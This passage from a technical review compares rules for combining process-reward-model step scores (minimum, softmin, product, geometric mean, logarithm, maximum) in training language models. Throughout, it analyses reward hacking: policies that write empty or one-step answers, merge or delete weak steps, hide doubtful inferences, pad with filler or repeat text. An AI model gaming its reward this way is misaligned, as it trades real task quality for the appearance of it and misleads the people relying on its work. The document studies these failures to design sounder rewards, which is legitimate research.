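In the example with one step left, this scheme gives the final step 0 if it scores 0.90 and −0.10 if it scores 0.50, which correctly favors the higher score. PURE's return differs because it doesn't subtract the earlier minimum. This makes the penalty for a new low larger when the earlier minimum is negative, and turns the penalty into a bonus when the earlier minimum is positive.

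### The softmin transform

To avoid rewriting the training program, PURE changes the scores and leaves the summing alone. It replaces each score with

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all steps of the attempt and T is a number called the temperature. The exponential terms act as weights that add up to 1 and favour low scores. As T approaches zero, the lowest score gets all the weight and every other transformed score becomes zero. Adding the transformed scores from step t onwards then gives exactly the return defined above.

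Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1, which is low enough that a step that is clearly the worst gets almost all the weight. In the five-step example, the step that scored 0.30 gets about 99%. When scores are close, the weight is spread more evenly. Scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 get weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so all three steps affect the result. This is probably an advantage, since few scorers can reliably distinguish 0.50 from 0.55.

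The transform has one odd property. If S is the sum of the transformed scores, the marginal reward of step i is its weight multiplied by

1 − (rᵢ − S)/T

This is negative for any step whose score is more than T above S. For example, two steps that score 0.50 and 0.70 give a sum of 0.524, but raising the 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the sum to 0.507. The better step loses weight as it improves, so the sum falls towards the lower score. PURE therefore slightly discourages improving steps that are already good. The transform also doesn't remove the bonus for a new low. In a two-step attempt whose first step scores 0.60, the second step's return is 0.37 if that step scores 0.50 and only 0.04 if it scores 0.90.

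Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a nine-step attempt from training. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The table compares the returns under the sum and under the transform at two temperatures. Their illustration uses T = 1, and the last column uses T = 0.1, as in training.

| Step | Score | Sum | Softmin, T = 1 | Softmin, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
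| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, all three planning steps gain probability and all six solution steps lose it. A policy trained this way learns to plan at length and never solve the problem, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Under the minimum, every step loses probability. Cheng and colleagues point out that the first wrong step loses the most, but this holds only at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the first five steps lose equally, although the scorer rated four of them at 0.75 or higher. So PURE shares a weakness of outcome rewards, which also lower the probability of sound steps before a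 mistake.

### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues first trained a scorer on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each. One version used only step scores, another used only verifiable rewards, and a third used step scores on every problem and verifiable rewards on a tenth of them.

The clearest result is that training was more stable with the minimum than with the sum. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifiable rewards. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training with the minimum was still stable after 200 steps.

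The next table gives accuracy for the same model. AMC23 is a set of 40 problems from an American competition.

| Training reward | Reported average of five tests | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Verifiable rewards | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus verifiable rewards on a tenth of problems | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

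The combined version's lead comes mostly from AMC23, where it solved nine more problems than the other two trained versions. On the remaining tests, all three are within a point of one another. The small lead of step scores over verifiable rewards seems to come from an arithmetic error, because the five accuracies listed for step scores average 48.3%, not the reported 49.3%. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which makes runs that later went wrong look better.

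The case for combining the two rewards is stronger on the other models. Excluding AMC23, the combined version averaged 44.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.0% for verifiable rewards alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%.

The team's training log, *Logs of PURE*, complicates the claim that summing causes the collapse. When the researchers supplied correct answers for all 8,000 problems instead of 800, training with the sum was stable too. It reached an average of 51.2%, slightly above the minimum's 50.9% with the same number of answers. The sum therefore seems to fail when there are too few known answers to keep training stable. AMC23 is also an unstable measure. Across four runs in the log that differed only in the number of problems and known answers, accuracy on AMC23 ranged from 65.0% to 82.5%, while the average of the other tests stayed between 44.1% and 46.0%.

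A comparison of temperatures is less informative than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.6% with T = 0.1 and 42.8% with both 0.01 and 1. The gap between 0.1 and 0.01 comes largely from two problems on each of the two smallest tests. The scores listed for T = 0.1 with verifiable rewards are also identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for step scores alone, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

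*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) also favours the minimum over the sum. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems without known answers. PURE, which uses the minimum, averaged 42.2% over six tests, while an ordinary PRM with summed scores averaged 36.9%. The policy trained with summed scores began to give long, repetitive answers. The gap may not be due to the rule alone, because PURE normally comes with its own scorer. The team's own method did best, at 48.5%. It trains a scorer to estimate the chance that each step is right given the earlier ones, and then adds the logarithms of those chances.

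### Answers with one step or none

PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone and logged the verifiable reward without using it. At training step 270, the verifiable reward fell sharply while the reward from step scores rose. The same thing happened in every run trained without verifiable rewards. They describe two exploits that remain possible under the minimum rule, both of which shorten the attempt.

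In the first, the policy writes its whole answer as a single step by leaving out the blank lines that the scorer uses to find step boundaries. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to an earlier version of their baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts once for every step. When that average is positive, every extra step lowers the first step's advantage, as in one of the formulas that Rahman and colleagues tried. PURE now uses a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

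In the second exploit, the policy writes almost nothing. It may answer a mathematics problem with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or return an empty response. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it has to score a step without information about whether anything else will follow. Because the step contains nothing false, it gets a high score. Cheng and colleagues consider this unavoidable with scorers of this design. They address it by adding some verifiable rewards, and suggest trying scorers that write out their reasoning.

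Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE using the same program and the same three policies, with three random seeds per setting. They compared two scorers built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The other learned from the same solutions without labels, by predicting where a language model would place the first error when judging a batch of solutions together.

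All three policies learned the empty-answer exploit when trained with the human-labelled scorer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in fewer than 50 updates, compared with 270 in the original work. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, since Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the rate that Cheng and colleagues had used for step scores alone. But both teams used the same rate when they added verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems, and their results still conflicted. Cheng and colleagues found that these rewards kept training stable. Gadetsky and colleagues found that they did not stop the hacking with the human-labelled scorer, and that the smallest policy began hacking earlier with them than without them.

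The scorer trained without labels held up better. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed 532 updates on its scores alone with no sign of hacking. The smaller policy averaged about 47% on three tests, roughly four points above the version trained with verifiable rewards. All the runs used the minimum, so the scorer evidently has a large effect on how long a policy can train under that rule without hacking the reward.

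The third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did hack this scorer after about 100 updates by writing one sensible step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and received a score of 0.99.

That score is reasonable because the step is correct, and a perfect correctness scorer would give it full marks. The fault is in the minimum rule, which scores one correct step as highly as a complete and correct solution. With the empty answer, the scorer also made an error, assigning about 0.65 to a response with no content. Under the minimum rule, a ten-step solution beats that response only if all ten steps score above 0.65.

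Gadetsky and colleagues then used the scorer that had learned without labels to produce labels, and trained a third scorer on them by ordinary supervised learning. With this third scorer, the policy now wrote complete solutions, but as one long step. They conclude that the pattern of the labels largely determines which exploit appears. The result also shows that a policy can merge all its steps without the baseline that Cheng and colleagues had blamed for the merging.

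Taking the minimum also does nothing to discourage repetition if the scorer accepts the repeated steps. In one run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a combination of verifiable rewards and step scores, with the weight on the step scores doubled. Training collapsed at step 365, a few updates after long, repetitive responses with correct final answers first appeared. The answer checker marked these responses correct, and the PRM's training data had contained nothing similar. Treating such responses as wrong barely helped, because the policy began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

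### Minimum and mean on medical questions

PROSE directly tests the minimum against the mean. Fan and colleagues wanted to adapt a model to a set of medical questions without knowing the answers. An existing method, test-time reinforcement learning, treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. This works well in mathematics but improved results only slightly on multiple-choice medical questions.

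To find out why, Fan and colleagues gave a model the same mathematics problems with and without four answer options. Training steadily improved accuracy without the options, but with them accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Wrong attempts at an open question tend to produce different answers, so few of them match a mistaken majority and earn a reward. With only four options, many wrong attempts agree by chance, and training reinforces their shared mistake.

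PROSE therefore ignores agreement and uses the lowest step score as the reward, with scores from a medical PRM that has eight billion parameters. An attempt gets zero if the program can't find a final answer in it, so the model can't exploit the reward by stopping after one good step. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across four sets of medical questions from 63.5% to 74.0%. Rewarding the majority answer instead raised it to 67.1%.

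Using the scorer in training also worked better than using it for selection. With 16 attempts per question, majority voting with the trained Llama model was right 74.9% of the time on average, while the best method of selecting among the untrained model's attempts reached 70.0%. The advantage disappeared with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, perhaps because a model that small can't reliably produce better reasoning even when trained to. Best-of-16 selection averaged 63.3% with that policy, and PROSE averaged 61.4%.

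To compare the rules, the team changed only how step scores were combined, using a set of five-option questions. Training with the minimum raised accuracy 8.5 points above the untrained model's, while training with the mean left it 0.9 points below. The reward under the mean still came close to its highest possible value of 1.0, whereas the reward under the minimum levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75.

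Fan and colleagues explain the failure of the mean by dilution, in which the policy surrounds a weak step with easy ones. Dilution can't fully explain the failure if the reward was really close to 1.0. In a ten-step attempt with a mean of 0.98, the scores fall short of 1 by a total of 0.20, so even the lowest is at least 0.80. Such an attempt would also earn more under the minimum than the attempts that PROSE learned to write. The policy trained with the mean had probably found a kind of text in which nearly every step scores well, whether or not the answer is right. If so, the minimum didn't rule out this hack, but it may have made it harder to find, because replacing one weak step with such text raises the mean immediately but raises the minimum only if that step was the lowest. Scoring the responses from the failed run with the minimum would show whether it rewards this hack too.

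### Raising the minimum without a better step

A policy can raise its minimum step score by improving its weakest step, but also by deleting that step, merging it with a stronger one or hiding it. Fan and colleagues claim that the minimum can rise only when the weakest step improves, and Pan and colleagues similarly describe PURE as forcing a model to improve the weakest link in its reasoning. Both statements would be true if the steps were fixed, as the contributors are on Hirshleifer's island.

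The table shows what the five-step attempt would earn after each of several changes. The scores after each change are assumptions, except in the last row, which uses the score Gadetsky and colleagues observed for empty answers.

| Change | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 4.00 |
| Improve step 3 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.30 |
| Delete step 3, and the scorer doesn't notice the gap | 0.90 | 3.70 |
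| Delete step 3, and the next step falls to 0.50 because of the gap | 0.50 | 3.30 |
| Merge all the steps into one that scores 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Stop after step 2 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Write nothing | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Every change raises the minimum, and four of the five evasions raise it more than the honest improvement does. Even if the scorer marks down the gap left by deleting the bad step, the deletion raises the minimum as long as the gap lowers it less than the bad step did. If the reward is the sum of the step scores instead, only the honest improvement raises it.

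Hiding a weak step means keeping the doubtful inference but presenting it so that the scorer has little to mark down. A policy might assert a result it should derive, or bury a questionable claim in a long paragraph of sound algebra. In a medical answer, it might describe the symptoms accurately, explain each possible diagnosis correctly, and then name one without saying why. Each scored step would be true, but the doubtful inference, the choice among the diagnoses, would not appear as a step. PROSE's check for a final answer wouldn't catch this, because the response does contain one.

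So far, there is clearer experimental evidence of merging and stopping early than of hiding, perhaps partly because hiding is hard to measure. A researcher can count steps automatically but has to read a solution closely to notice a missing argument. PROSE's gain in accuracy suggests that evasion did not dominate in that experiment, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether the written reasoning became more complete.

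The policy gains less from changing the number of steps if it doesn't control where each step begins and ends. A designer could cut the text into pieces of fixed length, or have a separate program identify the individual claims. Neither would make the policy write down a missing inference. For that, the scorer has to judge whether each step follows from what has been written, as well as whether it is true.

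### How much a policy can learn from one score

The minimum uses only one of the twenty scores in a twenty-step attempt. *VeriGate* argues that combining step scores into one trajectory reward, by the minimum or the product, wastes the detail that makes them useful and lets a single biased score distort the result. Its method instead adds up future step scores, and only when every attempt in a group has a wrong final answer. Its experiments compare this method with the product but not with the minimum.

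PURE's learning speed is evidence against the strongest form of this objection. Cheng and colleagues found that training with step scores took about 30% as many training steps as training with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems, so the minimum carries enough information for a model to learn quickly.

However, verifiable rewards are a weak baseline for this comparison, because the model learns nothing from them when a group's attempts all succeed or all fail. The minimum still distinguishes an attempt whose worst step scores 0.40 from one whose worst step scores 0.10. Fan and colleagues found that these differences help. Accuracy on the five-option questions was 72.4% when the lowest score was the reward, and 70.9% when they used the PRM only to choose an answer for the policy to match. To show that the minimum loses little by ignoring the other scores, Cheng and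 colleagues would have needed to compare it with a stable rule that uses every score, but their only alternative that used every score, the sum, collapsed. They also counted training steps rather than computing time, and each training step included running a seven-billion-parameter scorer on every attempt.

PURE also gives earlier steps a non-zero return more often than later ones. The first step always receives the lowest score as its return, but the last step does so only if it is the worst. If the worst of twenty steps is equally likely to be anywhere, the tenth step gets a non-zero return in 55% of attempts and the last in 5%. The softmin transform reduces this imbalance slightly when scores are close. PROSE avoids it by giving every step the same reward, but this also penalizes steps that came after the mistake.

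In a competition problem with about ten steps, the policy can make up for this by sampling more attempts. That would be harder in a task with hundreds of tool calls, because the late steps would almost never receive a signal and a single false alarm from the scorer could set the reward for the entire attempt.

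## Multiplying step scores

Unlike the minimum, which uses only the lowest score, the product uses every score, and it still drops sharply when one of them is bad. It also has a justification that the other rules lack. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

### When the product is the right quantity

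In the simplest case, a verifier such as a calculator or a compiler scores each step 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies these scores, so an attempt earns 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

Most verifiers are less certain and give a probability instead. The chain rule of probability states that

P(all correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × … × P(step n correct, given all earlier steps correct)

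*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses scores close to this form. Each score is the probability that a step contains no error, given the problem and the steps so far. The solution's score is the product of its step scores.

If the scores follow the chain rule exactly, their product doesn't depend on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose a policy splits a step that has a 0.81 chance of being right, and the first half has a 0.90 chance. The second half, given the first, must then also have a 0.90 chance, so the product stays at 0.81. The sum would rise from 0.81 to 1.80, and the mean, geometric mean, minimum, maximum and last score would all rise to 0.90. Merging the 0.30 and 0.90 steps of the five-step example would give one step with a score of 0.27 and leave the product at 0.22. Adding a restatement that can't be wrong also leaves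 the product unchanged, because it scores 1.

Multiplying step scores gives the probability that the whole solution is right if each score is the probability that its step is right given that all earlier steps are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the policy has misread the problem, in which case all ten of its steps are wrong, and otherwise they are all right. The correct scores are then 0.90 for the first step and 1 for each of the others, and their product is 0.90. A verifier that judges each step separately would give 0.90 ten times, and the product would be 0.35 because it counts the same risk ten times. Ten success forecasts of 0.90 also multiply to 0.35, although each one already estimates the probability that the whole attempt succeeds.

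### Why shorter attempts score higher

Twenty correct steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36, while five such steps have a product of 0.77. The lower score for the longer attempt is appropriate if each step has a 5% risk of error. But the verifier may give 0.95 to every correct step, in which case the policy can more than double its reward just by writing five steps instead of twenty.

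Deleting a step that scores s divides the product by s, as long as the other scores stay the same. Deleting the 0.30 step from the example attempt raises the product from 0.22 to 0.73, while repairing that step so that it scores 0.90 raises the product only to 0.66. Deletion has the same effect on the product as replacing the step with one that scores 1, the maximum, so no repair can raise the product further.

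A good verifier would lower the next step's score because of the gap. Deleting the faulty step would earn less than leaving it in only if the next step's score fell from 0.90 to below 0.27, and less than repairing it only if that score fell below 0.81. A verifier that followed the chain rule would make the first adjustment automatically, because the next step's score would reflect the risk of both the missing step and the next one.

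The product also favors stopping early more than the minimum does. The unfinished answer that Gadetsky and colleagues found, a single correct step that scored 0.99, would tie with a complete solution of ten steps scoring 0.99 each under the minimum, but would score higher under the product, 0.99 to 0.90.

These problems arise because the policy chooses the number of factors, and they disappear when the designer fixes it. For example, *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a reasoning model on the product of a task score and an efficiency score. The policy can lower either score but can't remove it from the product.

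### The geometric mean

The usual correction for length is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. Twenty steps at 0.95 each then score 0.95, the same as five steps at 0.95. The table compares the product and the geometric mean on the example attempt.

| Change to the attempt | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Raise step 3 from 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
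| Delete step 3 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Delete step 3, and step 4 falls to 0.50 because of the gap | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Split step 2 into two steps that score 0.95 each | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Add five filler steps that score 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The geometric mean still rewards some deletions. Deleting a step raises the mean if the step scored below it and lowers the mean if the step scored above it. The policy therefore has no incentive to delete good steps, as it does under the product, but it still has a reason to drop the worst one.

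The geometric mean also lets filler dilute an error, as the plain mean does. The five filler steps raise it about as much as increasing step 3's score from 0.30 to 0.56 would. The policy can also gain by splitting a sound step, because the geometric mean, unlike a product that follows the chain rule, depends on where the step boundaries fall.

A compromise is to add up the logarithms of the scores and divide by n^α. This ranks attempts as the product does when α = 0 and as the geometric mean does when α = 1. At α = 0.5, the attempt scores −0.68. Deleting step 3 raises this to −0.16, and adding the five filler steps instead raises it to −0.56, so this version rewards both omission and padding.

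Neither problem arises with a fixed list of criteria. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains a language model to modify molecules so that they meet several requirements at once. Its GRPO reward is the geometric mean of one score per requirement, which the paper describes as a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation is loose, since the example attempt has a minimum of 0.30 and a geometric mean of 0.74.

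### An experiment with deleted steps

Verifiers rescore the rest of a solution after a step is deleted, so arithmetic alone can't show how often omitting a step helps. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, October 2026) measures this for best-of-N selection. Zheng took 32 attempts at each problem from two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500, and deleted one step from one attempt, leaving the rest of the attempt and its final answer unchanged. A scorer then rated the shortened version, which replaced another of the 32 attempts. Zheng counted a flip if the rule then picked a different attempt.

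He repeated this with seven scorers, which gave 14 combinations of scorer and problem set. The product flipped more often than the geometric mean in all 14, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). The difference was statistically significant in 11. Five combinations show how much the scorer matters.

| Scorer and problems | Flips with the product | Flips with the geometric mean |
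|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Skywork-7B, GSM8K | 24.1% | 9.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, MATH-500 | 19.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 4.0% | 3.2% |

The InternLM2 scorer, which had by far the largest gap, is a general reward model adapted to score steps. The gap for the Qwen scorer is small enough to be due to chance. The product matters most in practice for the Qwen scorer, because its developers, Zhang and colleagues, multiply its scores. The minimum flipped 10.1 points less often than the product on average, and it selected about as well as the product in OpenAI's 2023 work.

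Some flips could have occurred because the shortened attempt had replaced a previous winner. When Zheng excluded those cases, the average gap was 9.9 points, and every remaining flip was to the shortened attempt.

The scores did reflect some of the gaps. Zheng found that deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a restatement or comment. This held for every scorer, with differences of 9 to 41 percentage points. The two kinds of deletion came mostly from different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of this result.

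On the unedited attempts, choosing between the product and the geometric mean made no detectable difference to the Qwen scorer's accuracy. Both rules picked a correct answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 the product was right 372 times and the geometric mean 369. The rules disagreed more often than these totals show, picking different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems.

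It is less clear whether the disagreement matters to readers. Human judges compared 200 pairs of solutions that the two rules ranked differently after a deletion. A majority preferred the solution favored by the geometric mean in 113 pairs and the one favored by the product in one pair, and had no preference in 84. But in 420 pairs from the unedited attempts, a majority had no preference in 374. Serious omissions may be rare when a policy is not rewarded for leaving things out.

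Zheng tested selection but didn't train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy would learn to omit steps. It does show that a policy could get a higher score by omitting them.

### O-ring production

Economics also has a counterpart to multiplying step scores. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) studied production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one type, the O-rings, malfunction.

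In Kremer's model, each of n workers performs one task. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives their work on average. Leaving out machinery, expected output is

n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. The marginal product of one worker's skill is nB times the product of everyone else's, so skill is worth most among skilled colleagues. Take two workers with q = 0.9 and two with q = 0.5, in a process with two tasks. Pairing like with like gives products of 0.81 and 0.25, which add up to 1.06. Mixed pairs give 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Kremer shows that firms will therefore end up with workers of similar skill, and that small differences in skill cause large differences in output. Over twenty tasks, a skill of 0.95 preserves 36% of the value and a skill of 0.90 only 12%.

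A policy can't move its good steps elsewhere, but the same multiplication determines how much it gains by improving them. In the example attempt, raising the second step's score from 0.90 to 1 adds 0.024 to the product. If the third step scored 0.01 instead of 0.30, the same improvement would add only 0.0008, while the marginal reward of the third step would still be 0.73. Nearly all the incentive is then to fix the third step, which is sensible if the policy can fix it, but if it can't, its other steps stop improving too.

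Unlike the product of step scores, Kremer's formula also multiplies by n, the number of tasks, so a longer process is worth more if it succeeds. If the value per worker stays the same, output is highest with 19 or 20 tasks when everyone's skill is 0.95, and with 9 or 10 when it is 0.90. This fits Kremer's finding that more skilled workers use technologies with more tasks. Without the factor n, the shortest process is best at any skill below 1. But multiplying a training reward by n would not be safe, because the policy can change n. Adding a filler step that scores 0.95 to a five-step solution would multiply the reward by 6/5 × 0.95 = 1.14.

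The model also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good chef. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones contrasts this with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. A proof resembles O-ring production because adding a second weak argument doesn't fix the first. Gathering examples for a report is closer to foolproof work, so a sum makes more sense there than a product.

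### Taking the logarithm

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The five scores in the example become −0.05, −0.11, −1.20, −0.11 and −0.05, which add up to −1.52. A standard training program can do this addition without modification. Adding filler can't raise the total, but omitting a step still can, since deleting the third step removes the −1.20.

Taking the logarithm of the product does not affect selection, because it preserves the ranking of attempts. It does change training, because the marginal reward for raising a step's score s becomes 1/s, regardless of how the other steps score.

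This matters even under GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose three of four attempts get the third step wrong, and their other steps vary in quality.

| Third step | Product of the other four scores | Advantage with the product | With the geometric mean | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | +1.73 | +1.72 | +1.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | −0.57 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
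| 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.53 | −0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.59 | −0.76 | −0.89 |

The product gives the three failures almost identical scores, so the model learns almost nothing from the differences among them. The geometric mean and the logarithm preserve those differences.

The drawback of multiplying scores is sensitivity to values near zero, whose logarithms have no lower limit. Programs therefore set a minimum score, which in Zheng's case is 10⁻³⁰, with a logarithm of about −69. One mistaken zero from the scorer would then lower the product as much as 1,350 steps scored at 0.95.

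Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give a more principled reason to use the logarithm. When training includes a penalty for drift from a reference model, the best possible policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

(reference model's probability of y) × exp(u(y) ÷ γ)

where u is the reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. If u is the logarithm of the chance that y is good and γ is 1, the exponential turns it back into that chance. The trained policy then writes what the reference model would write if someone kept only the good responses. If u were the chance itself, a response that was certain to be good would gain only a factor of e, about 2.7, over one that was certain to be bad.

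The team applied this to several properties of one response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each property has its own reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Its rewards have meaning only as differences. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that a person would prefer the first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a response good on a property if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The combined reward is

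u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ*)

where rᵢ is the response's reward for property i and rᵢ* is the reference response's. If the judgments on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, this is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on all of them. It works as a soft version of "all of these": falling far below the reference on one property is expensive, while going far above it adds almost nothing. With successive steps, the chain rule would make the independence assumption unnecessary, provided that each score took the earlier steps into account.

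One response has a 0.90 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw rewards, which are the log-odds of these chances, scores the two equally, because the second response's higher reward on one property offsets its lower reward on the other. Summing the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which favours the first response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

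Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be both helpful and harmless, using several strengths of the drift penalty. The reference for harmlessness was a response such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was a reward that only about 15% of the starting model's responses exceeded. A separate model judged the results. The log-sigmoid sum beat the ordinary sum at every amount of drift. With the ordinary sum, the policy usually got worse on one of the two properties, and its quality declined when it drifted far. Some of the gain probably doesn't come from combining scores, because the same transformation also helped when the team trained on a single property.

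### Two comparisons from 2026

In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared the geometric mean with four other rules on questions about images. A scorer rated the steps of eight attempts at each question, and each rule picked one attempt. The attempts came from InternVL2.5 models of three sizes. The table gives overall accuracy.

| Rule | 8B model | 26B model | 38B model |
|---|---|---|---|
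| Geometric mean | 41.7% | 46.8% | 55.2% |
| Position of the first error, as a share of the attempt's length | 41.3% | 46.3% | 54.7% |
| Share of steps marked correct | 41.0% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Runs of consecutive correct steps | 40.7% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Average with more weight on later steps | 39.5% | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| One attempt, no selection | 32.8% | 37.2% | 45.4% |

The rules rank in the same order for all three models, but the top two are never more than half a point apart. Selecting at all helped far more than choosing the best rule. The five rules did not include the plain product, so the comparison doesn't show whether correcting for length helped.

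The paper suggests that the geometric mean benefits from using the size of each score, whereas some other rules use only its sign. That can't be the whole explanation, because the weighted average also uses size and came last.

The same system uses a second geometric mean, which is open to dilution. The policy lists the facts it has read from the image, a separate model checks each one, and the geometric mean of the results measures how far to trust the attempt's visual steps. A claim without support scores one in a million instead of zero. If all the other claims are perfect, one unsupported claim among five lowers the mean to 0.06, but one among twenty lowers it only to 0.50. A policy could therefore hide a misreading by listing many easy observations with it. It could also leave the misreading off the list. People who checked 1,780 steps found that models with no training reward for hiding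 anything had failed to declare 5.9% of the steps that depended on the image.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, compared a product with a weighted sum for models that operate software by clicking and typing. Their system divides an attempt into groups of actions with a common subgoal. It scores each action and each group, and the reward for an action is

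action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

The 0.1 keeps a useful action in a failed group from losing all its credit. On a benchmark of actions that people had labelled good or bad, this formula matched the labels 81.2% of the time. A plain product and an equally weighted sum each matched them 80.9% of the time.

The plain product and the sum were bound to tie because exactly the same six pairs of scores pass both tests. Each score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The team counted an action as good if the product was at least 0.5 or, for the sum, if the average was at least 0.8, a threshold they had chosen to maximise accuracy. The 0.1 admits one more pair, an action score of 0.8 with a group score of 0.6. Judging by the percentages, this changed the result for a single action.

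The two rules would differ more in training, where the size of the reward matters. A perfect action in a worthless group earns 0.1 under Shang and colleagues' formula and 0.5 under the sum. The team trained a policy with its formula, adding the formula's rewards to the outcome advantage, but did not train one with the sum. The policy completed 34.5% of 140 tasks in a browser, a spreadsheet and a presentation program, averaged over three evaluations, compared with 30.4% for outcome rewards alone. The standard deviation between evaluations was more than five percentage points.

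## Rewarding the best step or the last one

The minimum and the product both fall when one step is bad, whereas the maximum keeps only the highest score. It is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule applied to the steps of a single attempt. In a 2024 experiment, selecting solutions by the maximum yielded better ones than selecting by the minimum or the product, even though the maximum seems wrong for a proof, where one sound line would earn full reward however many errors surrounded it. The scores in that experiment were forecasts of success, and other researchers recommend keeping only the last score for forecasts.

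### Rules that resemble the maximum

The attempt with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95 earns 0.95 under the maximum, and would still earn 0.95 if its three middle steps scored zero.

Some verifiers give each step the probability that it is wrong. Penalising the maximum of these error scores is equivalent to rewarding the minimum correctness score, so it is a weakest-link rule. In the example, the error scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, and the highest, 0.70, is 1 minus the lowest correctness score, 0.30.

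Best-of-N selection also takes a maximum, but over whole attempts rather than steps. Any rule can combine the step scores within each attempt. If that rule is the minimum, for example, the selected attempt is the one whose lowest step score is highest.

The last score equals the maximum if the scores rise until the end, as forecasts of success often do in a solution that works. The two differ when an attempt goes wrong late. If the forecasts are 0.60, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05, the last score is 0.05, but the maximum is 0.95 because success looked likely after the second step.

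### Why the maximum selected well in 2024

In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained scorers on labels from Monte Carlo completion, a method they called model-induced process supervision (MiPS). They mainly used soft labels, the share of completions that succeeded. Google's PaLM 2 models generated the solutions to problems in school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short Python programming (MBPP).

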